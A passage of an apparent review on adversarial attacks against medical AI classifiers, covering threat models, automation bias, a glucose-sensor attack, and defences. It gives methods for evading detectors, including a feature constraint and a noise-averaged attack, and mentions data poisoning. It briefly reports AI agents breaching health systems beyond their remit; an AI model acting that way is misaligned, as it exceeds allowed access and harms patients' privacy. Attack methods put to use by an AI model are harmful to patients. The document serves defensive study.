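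The reading changed for about a quarter of the images with several diseases, and in those cases the attack may have forged a finding. But a clinician may also read the same X-ray differently on another day, and the paper reports no repeat readings of unaltered images. It seems to rely on a single clinician and doesn't say how many images that person read. It also doesn't report how the classifiers did on X-rays that the generator had rebuilt without an attack, so the rebuilding itself may explain some of their errors.

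Other generators are designed to forge medical images. Chang and colleagues describe Jekyll, which turns a patient's chest X-ray or retinal image into one that appears to show a disease the attacker chooses.

Generators can also invent a whole X-ray. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study of 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them generated. Before the radiologists knew the purpose of the study, 41% of them noticed that some images were artificial. Once they knew, they told real X-rays from generated ones with 75% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, they diagnosed both kinds about equally well, with around 92% accuracy. A good classifier would likewise read the generated images correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that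 an invented image should be easier to catch in practice than an edited one, because it may not fit the patient's history and earlier scans.

### How often wrong advice sways clinicians

When a change is invisible, human review works only if clinicians trust their own reading over the software's answer. Recent experiments have tested whether they do when AI advice is wrong, but not with adversarial examples.

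Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US hospital clinicians to make treatment decisions online for patients with acute respiratory failure, using case descriptions that included X-rays and laboratory results. For conditions that the software had mostly got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on their own and 50% when they saw its predictions. The share of necessary treatments they left out rose from 31% to 41%. When clinicians were told that the software had withheld those predictions, they still left out 42%. A detector that blocks a suspicious answer may therefore not restore clinicians' normal performance.

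The way software presents its advice also affects how often clinicians accept its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, some of them with diagnoses from GPT-4. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a plain answer gave the same wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases, while those who saw a ranked list of five possibilities gave its top answer in 63% to 80%. These figures overstate the influence of the advice, because some radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided.

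*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that comes closest to an attack because the researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors given errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3%, while those given unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%.

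An earlier mammography experiment, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Its 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which built their trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Some results are more encouraging. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026), AI help turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only 33 of 800 readings by junior doctors, though the 800 include readings where the advice was right. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), when most of the radiologists disagreed with the software, they were right 76 times out of 86. This count excludes cases where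 most of them agreed with a wrong answer.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found that radiologists acting as second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong opinion from AI than an equally wrong one from a colleague, mainly because they dismissed the AI's false alarms. When the first reader, human or AI, had missed a cancer, the second reader found it in only 20 of 52 readings. An attack that hides a disease may therefore be more likely to get past a second reader than one that causes a false alarm.

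These experiments may overstate the effect of an attack. Software tends to make ordinary errors on difficult cases, where clinicians are also unsure, but an attack can cause an error on an easy case, which a clinician should find easier to reject. The experiments may also understate the effect, because attacked models can be extremely confident in their wrong answers, and clinicians may find a confident answer more persuasive.

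### Results that no clinician reads

In some settings no clinician looks at the raw result before the software gives its answer, and sometimes none looks afterwards. In 2018, for example, the FDA approved a program that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and makes a diagnosis without a clinician. A smartwatch can classify a heart tracing that no doctor ever sees. Models that predict deterioration in intensive care may use hundreds of values per patient, far more than a doctor would check before responding to an alarm. Clinicians don't read gene-expression profiles either, although a pathologist can still examine the tumour sample under the microscope.

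Radiologists still read most scans, although JUCM reports that the head of New York City's public hospital system is ready to replace them with AI for some uses. Where software only sorts the queue, a radiologist eventually sees the image, but a false "normal" can delay the reading of an urgent scan.

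## Who could alter a result, and how would it reach a treatment decision?

For an altered result to harm a patient, someone must have the access and a reason to alter it, and the classifier's wrong answer must change the patient's care. In nearly all the experiments, the attacker already controls the classifier's input. In practice, a result passes through several people and systems before it reaches the classifier.

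### From the patient to the decision

| Point | Who could change the data there | What could expose the change |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The patient, or someone who gives a sample in the patient's place | Supervised sampling, comparison with earlier results |
| Sensor or laboratory | Staff who take or analyse the sample, anyone who controls the device | A second measurement on different equipment |
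| Record and transfer | Staff with permission to edit, administrators, intruders | Comparison with the laboratory's or scanner's own copy |
| Classifier | The company that runs the software | Running the same input on a separate copy of the software |
| Decision | Whoever enters or approves the recommendation | Comparison with the software's original answer |

Where someone changes the data determines who else sees the change. If a patient hands in another person's urine, the laboratory, the doctor and the classifier all work from the same misleading sample. If an intruder changes only the copy of a scan that goes to the software, the radiologist still opens the original. Nobody looks at the altered copy, so the perturbation doesn't have to be realistic, and it can be much larger than most published attacks allow.

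Pal and colleagues mention attackers who change images before the model receives them, take over the systems that process them or modify data in transit. They describe the possible results, such as a suppressed detection or a false alert, as theoretical. Gaining access may not be the hardest part of an attack, because imaging systems have the most security problems of any connected medical devices, according to *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020). It attributes these problems mainly to outdated infrastructure and how people use the systems.

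### Attackers and their motives

Chang and colleagues describe five groups who might be able to change a classifier's input or query the model.

Patients generally can't access a hospital's software, but they supply some of the data themselves, especially in telemedicine. A patient might want a false negative to avoid the stigma of a disease, or a false positive to move up a waiting list for surgery. Such a patient probably knows nothing about the model and may get only one attempt, so they are much more likely to report worse symptoms than to compute a perturbation.

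Doctors and nurses can change the data and see the model's answers, so they can try several versions of an input. They rarely know the model's weights. They would alter a result to justify unnecessary treatment or to support a fraudulent claim. They also write the clinical notes, and Chang and colleagues cite an attack that uses small typing errors to make software predict the wrong billing codes. Doctors often write notes in a hurry, so a few more errors would be hard to notice.

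Insurers and other outside organisations may have the most money at stake, but they have little access to the models and would probably need a partner. Criminals can exploit weaknesses in image archives and old operating systems, though they seldom control the model.

Companies that run the software know the most about it. Researchers usually assume that such a company runs the model honestly but may try to learn private information from the data. Chang and colleagues drop this assumption in their BiomedCLIP experiment. But a company with full access could change the model's answer directly. It would have a reason to perturb the input only if it expected someone to inspect the software or rerun the case later.

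The same person rarely has both access to the data and knowledge of the model. Patients and staff can change the data most easily but know little about the model, while the provider knows the model but has easier ways to cheat. A conspiracy could combine access and knowledge, but it would involve more people who might talk.

An attacker's likely profit also varies with what the AI is used for. Chang and colleagues found no published attack on AI for surgery and suggest that an attacker might gain too little to cover the cost.

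### Simpler ways to the same end

Evasion helps with insurance fraud only when the insurer requires a result and uses software to check it. Otherwise, a doctor can bill for a service that never took place without having to fool a classifier.

Swapping a sample is also easier than computing a perturbation. Blood from a sick person satisfies every biological rule because a real body produced it. It should mislead any accurate classifier without an attack on the model. Unlike a retinal photograph, a tube of blood has no visible features that identify its owner. A laboratory might still notice a different blood group or an implausible change from the patient's earlier results.

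An intruder who can edit a hospital's records may also be able to edit the final report. Changing "no disease" to "disease" requires no machine learning and doesn't depend on any weakness in the classifier. A saboteur who wants to harm many patients might prefer to poison the classifier's training data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical case in which an insider adds about 250 corrupted images to a training set of a million, and the model then misses early lung cancers for years.

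Criminals who want money can shut down the hospital's computers and demand a ransom without having to understand any test results. In June 2024, a ransomware group attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in London. TechNadu's *2024 NHS Ransomware Attack Still Causes Healthcare Disruption* reports 122 patient safety incidents and, by early 2026, a backlog of about 161,560 unfiled pathology reports. Staff at one NHS trust were still copying laboratory results by hand, which can introduce wrong values.

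An evasion attack is worth the trouble mainly when the attacker can change the software's input but not its output, and when someone may later compare that input with the patient or with earlier images. The output must also have a real effect on the decision, and the attack is more worthwhile if the attacker can reuse it on many cases. A clinic that regularly submits its own photographs to an insurer's software could meet all these conditions. An intruder in a hospital network usually has easier options.

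### Falsified glucose readings

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) follows an attack further towards treatment than most studies do. It examines a diabetes system in which a sensor on the body measures glucose every few minutes and sends the readings to a phone app. A model predicts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the app uses the prediction to suggest an insulin dose. The patient can inject the dose or let the app control an insulin pump.

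The model in the commercial app the researchers had in mind is confidential, so they attacked a published one. It is an LSTM, like the network in the study of intensive-care records. They used eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. Without an attack, the model's typical error was about 18 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

The simulated attacker could see meals, insulin doses and finger-prick measurements but could change only the sensor's readings. A program searched for false readings that would make the model predict high glucose, which the researchers defined as more than 125 mg/dL in a fasting patient and more than 180 mg/dL after a meal. The false readings had to lie between the relevant threshold and 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the data.

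| True glucose | Situation | Lowest success rate in any patient | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of cases with normal or low glucose that the model classified as high under attack. Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that richer histories gave the more resistant patients more robust models, but they didn't test this.

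These are forged findings. Every false reading was already at or above the threshold for high glucose, so a patient with a true value of 65 after a meal would appear to have at least 180. Such readings support a prediction of high glucose. The paper doesn't compare this attack with sending the same high value every time, so we can't tell whether searching for specific readings was necessary. The study is better evidence that the system relies too much on a single sensor than that the model has a particular weakness.

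Elnawawy and colleagues conclude that the patient could receive a fatal overdose, but they calculated only glucose predictions and not doses. Many insulin calculators use a correction formula:

extra insulin = (predicted glucose − target) / correction factor

The correction factor is the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. Take a hypothetical fasting patient with a target of 120 mg/dL, a correction factor of 50 and a true glucose of 110. A false prediction of 190 leads to 1.4 units of insulin, which would lower glucose by about 70, to a dangerous 40. A false prediction of 130 leads to only 0.2 units, which would lower glucose to a harmless 100. The study would count both as successful attacks.

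For a patient whose true glucose is 65, even the prediction of 130 could be dangerous. Without a low-glucose warning, the patient might not eat the sugar needed to bring the level back up, and that would matter more than the extra insulin.

The risk then depends largely on whether a patient or a pump acts on the recommendation. A patient who injects insulin by hand can check a surprising dose with a finger-prick test, which this attacker can't alter. Low glucose also causes sweating and shaking, though a sleeping patient may not notice. An automatic pump could keep giving the wrong dose while the false readings continue, unless it limits the total dose or requires a second measurement.

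### From a wrong answer to harm

A wrong dose can harm a patient within an hour. A missed disease usually does harm more slowly, and its effect depends on whether anyone else looks at the result. If software screens retinal photographs without a clinician and reports a diseased eye as healthy, the next chance to catch the disease may be the next screening appointment. If software only decides which X-rays a radiologist reads first, a wrong result mainly causes delay.

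That delay may often be small. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* describes LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts in England in which AI flagged abnormal chest X-rays for early reading. The flags did not significantly shorten the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis, so suppressing them would probably not lengthen it much, at least in that setting. An individual patient could still wait longer if other people's flagged X-rays moved ahead in the queue.

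A false alarm normally leads to more tests, which often reveal the mistake, but the patient can be harmed before they do. A patient wrongly diagnosed with a heart attack may undergo an invasive examination of the coronary arteries before doctors find that the arteries are clear, and a biopsy for a forged tumour carries risks. Repeated false alarms can also lead staff to ignore real ones.

Elnawawy and colleagues estimated the worst consequence of a wrong answer for 20 FDA-authorised devices, and rated eight as potentially fatal. They reserved this rating for devices that staff use in emergencies, when there is too little time for an expert to check the answer. The eight include a monitor for spinal surgery, which fits that description, but also software for prostate cancer and a test for the origin of a tumour, where doctors normally have time for a second opinion. The ratings describe what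 could happen if every safeguard failed, but don't estimate how likely that is.

Human review helps less if clinicians defer to the software, and they often do even when its advice is wrong. Elnawawy and colleagues add that normal values vary widely between patients, and that staff in an emergency may have no earlier results to compare against.

Software can also affect treatment through the insurer, even if no clinician accepts its advice. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes an 83-year-old man with a painful back condition whose doctors asked Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, to approve a procedure. Medicare refused to cover a steroid injection that was part of it. The doctors sent more documents and asked again. After the third refusal, the patient learned that AI had made the decision. Nobody attacked the system, but the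 case shows that a patient could go without treatment because of a wrong output, even when his own doctors disagree with it.

Repeating a test catches an alteration only if the repeat avoids the point where the alteration happened. Running the same file through the same classifier normally gives the same wrong answer. Taking a new photograph avoids a perturbation that someone added to the old file, but not a patch on the camera lens. A new blood sample exposes an edited laboratory value, unless the intruder edits the second result too or the analyser is at fault. A classifier from another manufacturer may also be fooled, because attacks can transfer between models.

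### What has happened so far

There is no confirmed public case of an evasion attack on a medical classifier in clinical use. Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a system for managing blood glucose. They say pacemakers have been breached, but the news report they cite is about a recall of 500,000 devices over the risk of hacking. They also mention that former US Vice President Dick Cheney had the wireless function of his heart implant switched off for fear of an assassination attempt. Although this shows that people took the danger seriously, it is not evidence that anyone attempted such an attack.

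*Incident Report* (2026), an unsigned article on the website AI Security Wire, claims that attackers tampered with 340 to 400 chest X-rays over six weeks at an NHS trust in the east of England, using a universal perturbation. It shouldn't count as a documented case, because it names no trust, manufacturer or official, and no independent account seems to exist. Its details are also hard to reconcile. The attack supposedly aimed for confident negative results, yet the manufacturer reportedly noticed it because too many scores fell in the middle of the range.

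A better-documented warning concerns a bedside monitor. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that outsiders could alter the monitor's settings and that staff might then respond wrongly to the vital signs on its screen. "Backdoor" here means hidden access to the device, not a trigger in a trained model. SC Media's *Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 monitors may allow faulty patient readings* reports that researchers at the security company Claroty disagreed with the label and blamed an insecure design instead.

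The FDA says in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* that it knows of no incidents, injuries or deaths related to the vulnerabilities. Medical Device Network's *FDA issues cybersecurity risk alert over Contec patient monitor* reports the FDA's advice to look for differences between the vital signs on the screen and the patient's actual condition. This check needs no knowledge of the attack and would work equally well for a faulty sensor.

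The attacks that hospitals report mostly involve stolen data and lost services. The data affected by the attack on Synnovis included names and test request codes but no test results (East Sussex Healthcare NHS Trust, *Synnovis data incident*). In October 2026, a reported cyberattack cut off doctors' access to records and schedules at a clinic in Louisiana, though the clinic had not confirmed the cause (DysruptionHub, 2026, *Reported cyberattack disrupts care at Green Clinic in Louisiana*). A month later, a hospital in New Hampshire diverted ambulances and postponed elective care during a suspected attack (Topping, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*).

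The lack of confirmed evasion attacks is only moderate evidence that none has happened. A hospital whose classifier misses a disease will usually assume an ordinary error, and it may not keep the exact file that the software received. Ransomware is easier to detect because the attacker demands payment, but its frequency still suggests that criminals who get into a hospital's systems find extortion more rewarding than changing diagnoses.

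### How much expertise an attacker needs

Computing an adversarial example once required someone who could program the attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work for hospitals that want to check their own models. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions, and could use at most 40 commands to write and run four tests.

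Two of the four tests resemble evasion attacks. One applies the fast gradient sign method through a substitute model, and the other moves a patient's record towards one with the opposite prediction until the model's prediction changes. The third is an attempt to identify which patients were in the training data, and the fourth checks whether the model's probabilities match actual outcomes.

| AI model | Fully successful runs | Total cost |
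|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

In most of its failures, GPT-4o ended the session without submitting a report. Whenever it submitted results, its four test scores were accurate, although it once combined them wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 25 minutes to test all six clinical models in the study.

The agents had a lot of help. Their instructions included pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of each program, so they didn't have to devise an attack. They also had the model and the patient data, which an outsider would first have to obtain. All six targets were small models of tabular data, and Eniolade acknowledges that the task would need changes for the deep networks common in radiology. Newer agents may need less help, but this study didn't test that.

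The tests also didn't enforce biological limits. For the breast cancer data, the gradient attack could change every measurement by 0.15 on its original scale. The smoothness of the cell nuclei is typically about 0.1, so the attack can make it negative, which is impossible. The unprotected model's AUC fell by 0.996, but the altered records didn't describe possible tumours. The intensive-care models included age and sex among their eight inputs, and the instructions as described don't prevent changes to either. If the test specification is poor, an agent that follows it perfectly will still mislead a hospital about its risk.

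AI agents may also break into health systems without anyone intending it. ICT&health's *AI agents told to find health data hack health systems*, from October 2026, warns that agents may breach healthcare organisations' websites when they can't otherwise find the information they were told to get. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, describes unauthorised agents as a danger to personal information. Both reports are about access to data, and neither describes an agent altering a patient's results.

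If AI agents make break-ins easier, that helps someone planning ransomware at least as much as someone planning evasion, so it doesn't make evasion the better choice for an intruder. Making attack code easier to write matters more for a dishonest clinic, which already has legitimate access to its patients' images and previously lacked only the programming skill.

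## Do defences hold, and what do regulators require?

A hospital or insurer can train its classifier to resist attacks, screen inputs with a separate program, reject results that break biological rules, or check that nobody has changed the data since it was measured. Researchers often test these defences only against attackers who don't know about them. An adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, is a harder test and can give a very different result.

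### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss small on the original data. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it small even on the worst input an attacker could produce:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ in S

As before, S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. In practice, a program attacks each batch of training examples, usually with projected gradient descent, and then trains the network to label the attacked versions correctly. A ten-step attack makes training roughly 11 times slower, because every step needs its own gradient.

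It can also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, measured this loss on two public collections of heart tracings, one with a single lead and four classes, the other with 12 leads and nine classes. They used ensembles, which are groups of networks whose outputs are averaged. The table shows percentage accuracy under projected gradient descent. The attack strengths for the two collections are on different scales.

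| Tracings | Single lead, ordinary training | Single lead, adversarial training | 12 leads, ordinary training | 12 leads, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.8 | 83.4 | 80.3 | 58.4 |
| Weakest attack | 66.8 | 78.6 | 33.0 | 40.4 |
| Next weakest | 2.8 | 53.3 | 13.5 | 21.8 |
| Strongest attack | 0.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy by about half a percentage point when the networks used one ECG lead, and greatly improved their resistance to attack. When they used 12 leads, accuracy fell by 22 points and resistance improved much less. Wiedeman and Wang think the networks were too small to learn patterns that were both accurate and hard to disturb, and that this problem grows with the number of inputs.

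The trade is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough. Against the weakest attack in the table, the adversarially trained 12-lead ensemble would make fewer errors overall only if someone attacked about three quarters of all tracings. For the single-lead ensemble, the break-even point is about 4%, which is still far more than a hospital would expect. A dishonest clinic, however, might alter every image it sends to an insurer.

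Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of attack in S. If S includes forged findings, the training may teach the network to ignore real disease, as with SCAR.

Wiedeman and Wang train the networks in an ensemble to differ from one another, so that a perturbation is less likely to fool them all. They penalise networks for learning similar internal features and give each network different frequencies of the signal. If the networks disagree, the software can refer the tracing to a cardiologist. The method kept accuracy on unperturbed tracings at 85.6% and 80.3% on the two collections. Under a smooth attack of strength 50 on single-lead tracings, the ensemble was right only 3.9% of the time, but the share of answers that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all certainty thresholds, rose from 18.6% to 66.4%. An attacker who knew about the referral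 rule would look for a perturbation that makes all the networks agree on the wrong answer.

### Anomaly detectors and ROAST

An anomaly detector checks each input before the classifier receives it and leaves the classifier unchanged. The usual measures of a detector are recall, the share of attacks it catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks.

In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) argue that differences between patients make attacks harder to detect. They trained a detector on glucose readings from 12 people with diabetes. One patient's glucose often exceeded 130 milligrams per decilitre without any attack, so the detector missed many false high readings for that patient. It caught more of them in a patient whose glucose normally stayed lower. A detector trained on all patients together learns a range of normal readings wide enough to include false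 ones.

ROAST narrows that idea by training the detector on selected patients. It first simulates an attack on every patient and scores the attack's impact at each time t:

R(t) = S · Z(t)

Here Z(t) is the squared difference between the false and true values, and S (not the set of perturbations above) measures how strongly that measurement is associated with the outcome. ROAST then sorts the patients into two groups by how their scores change over time, and labels the group with the lower typical score "less vulnerable". The detector trains only on this group's data, both original and attacked. Including the attacked examples keeps the range of data it treats as normal from becoming so narrow that it raises too many false alarms.

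The label "less vulnerable" is debatable. Each test altered only one measurement, so S multiplies every patient's score by the same number and has no effect on the grouping. The score therefore reflects only the size of the change. A patient whose prediction flips after a tiny change would get a low score, although most researchers would call that prediction more vulnerable. In the glucose data, however, the label fits fairly well, since two of the three patients in the less vulnerable group were also the hardest to attack.

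| Dataset | Prediction | Altered measurement | Less vulnerable patients | Other patients | Largest gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | Future glucose | Glucose sensor reading | 3 | 9 | 27.8% |
| MIMIC | Death | Pacemaker rate | 889 | 12,111 | 89.8% |
| PhysioNet CinC | Sepsis | Heart rate | 11,299 | 29,037 | 3.13% |

The gains in the table are for a black-box attack and compare ROAST with training on normal data from all patients. Across three detectors and three datasets, recall rose by an average of 16.2% under the black-box attack and 3.93% under a white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method. These are relative gains, so a rise of 16.2% would raise recall from 0.50 to 0.58. ROAST also cut the detectors' training time by an average of 88.3%, not counting the time to simulate the attacks and group the patients.

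Most of the black-box average comes from one result, the 89.8% gain on MIMIC. The other eight combinations average about 7%. The MIMIC result is also the least impressive in practice, because the false pacemaker rates were between 150 and 200 beats per minute, while the highest real rate in the data was 130. A rule that flagged every rate above 130 would have caught all the false rates without any training.

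Elnawawy and colleagues also ran a broader test with four attacks and five detectors. Average recall for the more vulnerable patients rose from 0.65 to 0.71, so excluding them from training didn't reduce their protection. But the detectors still missed more than a quarter of the attacks. Against projected gradient descent, ROAST's recall was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 for detectors trained on original and attacked data from all patients.

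False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. Under the fast gradient sign method, one detector's precision fell from 0.60 to 0.39, so about six in ten of its alarms were false. Four of the five detectors also used a threshold that treats about half of the training data as abnormal. That suits ROAST's training data, half of which are attacks, but a detector trained only on normal readings would flag about half of the normal readings. For a glucose sensor that reports every five minutes, that would be about 144 false alarms a day.

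All these results assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Elnawawy and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew about it could search for readings that fool the model and also get past the detector, and they leave that test to future work.

### Detecting attacks through explanations

In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed look for signs of an attack in explanations of the model's predictions instead of in its inputs. They calculate SHAP values, which FIMBA used to rank genes, and train a second model to recognise the unusual patterns that attacks produce in them.

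On intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, LAVA, the attack that changes a few diagnosis codes, reduced a mortality model's accuracy from 81% to 43%. A detector distinguished attacked from genuine records with 77% accuracy. A version trained only on genuine explanations reached 65% to 66%, but only 53% on a second set of patient records, which is close to guessing if half the records were attacked.

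Attacks on X-rays were easier to detect. A detector trained on examples of one attack recognised that attack with 100% accuracy, but only 55% to 65% on a different attack. The best version trained on genuine explanations was 86% to 88% accurate on both. Watson and Al Moubayed suggest that an attacker could try to keep the SHAP values normal, but they didn't test this. The 77% result therefore applies to attackers who aren't trying to evade the detector.

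### Attacks shaped to pass a detector

Ma and colleagues found that simple detectors could recognise attacks on medical images almost perfectly from the classifier's internal values. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2020) explains why these detectors work and shows how an attacker can defeat them by disguising the attack.

For a classifier with two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to an internal value zᵢ in the last hidden layer is

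(1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

where p₁ is the probability of the class the attacker wants, and wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ are the weights that connect zᵢ to the two classes. The weights are fixed and 1 − p₁ is always positive, so the direction never changes. Every step of an ordinary attack pushes the internal values the same way, until they lie far outside the normal range.

The hierarchical feature constraint adds a penalty for this to the loss that the attack minimises:

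J = J_attack + Σ (λₗ / 2) · Dₗ²

Dₗ is the Mahalanobis distance in layer l between the image's internal values and the closest group of values from normal images. The weight λₗ sets how much each layer counts. The attack looks for an image that the network misclassifies but whose internal values stay typical of the class the attacker wants.

Yao and colleagues tested this with an iterative gradient attack and a budget of 1/256. The table shows each detector's AUC in per cent.

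| What the detector uses | Retina, ordinary attack | Retina, with constraint | Chest X-ray, ordinary attack | Chest X-ray, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of normal images nearby | 99.0 | 74.2 | 100 | 73.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.6 | 6.4 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Local geometry of the internal values | 99.8 | 78.3 | 100 | 48.6 |
| Support vector machine | 99.5 | 28.6 | 100 | 16.7 |
| Neural network | 100 | 60.0 | 100 | 31.8 |

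An AUC below 50% means the detector rated attacked images as more normal than genuine ones. A defender could also flag images that look too typical, but the attacker could then aim for an ordinary distance instead of the smallest one.

An attack is harder to hide without the model's weights. When the attacker knew only the network's design and had a budget of 4/256, the constraint reduced the attack's success on retinal photographs from 83.2% to 68.2%. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC still fell from 100% to 9.1%. High detection rates for ordinary attacks are therefore weak evidence that a detector would stop an attacker who tries to evade it.

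### A detector that supposedly cannot be evaded

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) describes a detector for radiology that adds a little random noise to each image and measures how far the classifier's output moves. The noise should hardly affect a genuine image but should disrupt a computed perturbation, so that the output moves back towards the correct answer. The detector repeats this eight times, takes the median and raises an alarm if the change exceeds two standard deviations of the changes seen in clean images.

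Across three network designs and three kinds of image (chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs), the detector caught an average of 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. If one image in 10,000 were attacked, it would raise about 316 false alarms for every attack it caught.

The detection rate excludes failed attacks and images that the classifier already misclassified. Excluding failed attacks is reasonable if the aim is to prevent wrong answers, but the rate then no longer covers all attacks. When Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska included all 624 chest X-rays for one network, detection fell to 86.1%.

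The test also made detection easier by stopping each iterative attack as soon as the predicted class changed. This leaves the altered image just past the boundary between the classes, where a little noise can push it back. A real attacker could continue until a little noise would no longer reverse the misclassification.

In their conclusion, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska cite "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" as a strength of the method. Their argument is that it is hard to create a perturbation that survives noise, but they report no attempt to do so. There is already reason for doubt. Most of Han and colleagues' altered heart tracings survived added noise and smoothing, and Chen and colleagues' perturbations survived random time shifts. The same approach suggests an obvious attack on this detector:

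maximise the average of L(θ, x + δ + η, y) over many random noises η, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

If the classifier gives the altered image and its noisy copies the same wrong answer with similar confidence, its output barely changes and the detector does not flag the image.

A fair test would give the attacker the classifier's weights, the noise level and the alarm threshold. It would report the share of all attacked images that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector, with the false-alarm rate held at 3% and several limits on how much the attacker can change each image. Success should approach 100% as the limit rises, because a large enough change can replace the image. If it doesn't, the attack is probably badly designed. If several well-designed attacks failed when only small changes were allowed, that would be good evidence for the detector, but not proof that no attack can succeed.

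Proof would require a mathematical guarantee. One exists for a related method, randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies gets the winning label, no perturbation with a straight-line length below

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With the detector's usual noise of σ = 0.03 and p = 99%, r is about 0.07. But changing all 150,528 numbers in a colour image by 0.01, the largest change that three of the study's attacks could make, gives a length of about 3.9. Covering that would take noise with a standard deviation of about 1.7, on a scale where pixels run only from 0 to 1, and no classifier could read an image that noisy.

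### Biological consistency checks

A consistency check rejects results that break a stated rule, such as the equation that links pH, bicarbonate and carbon dioxide. It needs no examples of attacks, and it catches attacks that ignore such rules, as the pacemaker data show. It fails when the attacker builds the rules into the search for an attack, as CAA did with intensive-care records. The attacker in the ROAST study can likewise read the patient's other values on a phone and choose a false heart rate that fits the blood pressure.

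A check helps less when an attacker can change more of the linked values. If a hospital allows a mismatch of 0.02 in the blood-gas equation, an attacker who can alter only the carbon dioxide value can raise it from 40 to about 41.9 millimetres of mercury without failing the check. With control of all three values, the attacker can record any combination that fits the equation. Checks are therefore most useful when they compare values from separate systems, such as a glucose sensor and a finger-prick test, because one break-in is less likely to reach both. They still can't detect a swapped blood sample whose results fit the record.

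### Proof that the data are unchanged

Data provenance is a record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. A scanner can provide one by computing a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each finished image and signing the hash with a secret key. The classifier's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature before accepting the image. If anyone has changed even one pixel, the hashes won't match.

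Digital signing has a large advantage over the other defences because it doesn't depend on what the change to the data looks like, so it works equally well against small perturbations, forged tumours and edited laboratory values. Knowledge of machine learning doesn't help the attacker, who needs the secret key or a flaw in the signing system to pass the check.

A digital signature can't help if someone alters the sensor or sample before the device signs the result. A patch on a camera lens, a diluted blood sample and another patient's urine all produce data with a valid signature. The ROAST attacker changes readings between the sensor and the phone app, so a signature added by the sensor would expose the change, but one added by the app would be applied to the false value. A dermatologist who controls the camera could photograph an altered picture on a screen, although the perturbation would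 have to still work after being photographed.

Hospitals also have legitimate reasons to compress images, resize them and remove patients' names, and each change breaks the original signature. The software that makes the change must sign the new version, which gives an attacker another system to target. Even so, signatures seem the most promising defence against intruders who edit stored or transmitted results. If hospitals also keep the exact file that the classifier received, investigators can later tell an attack from an ordinary error.

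### United States rules

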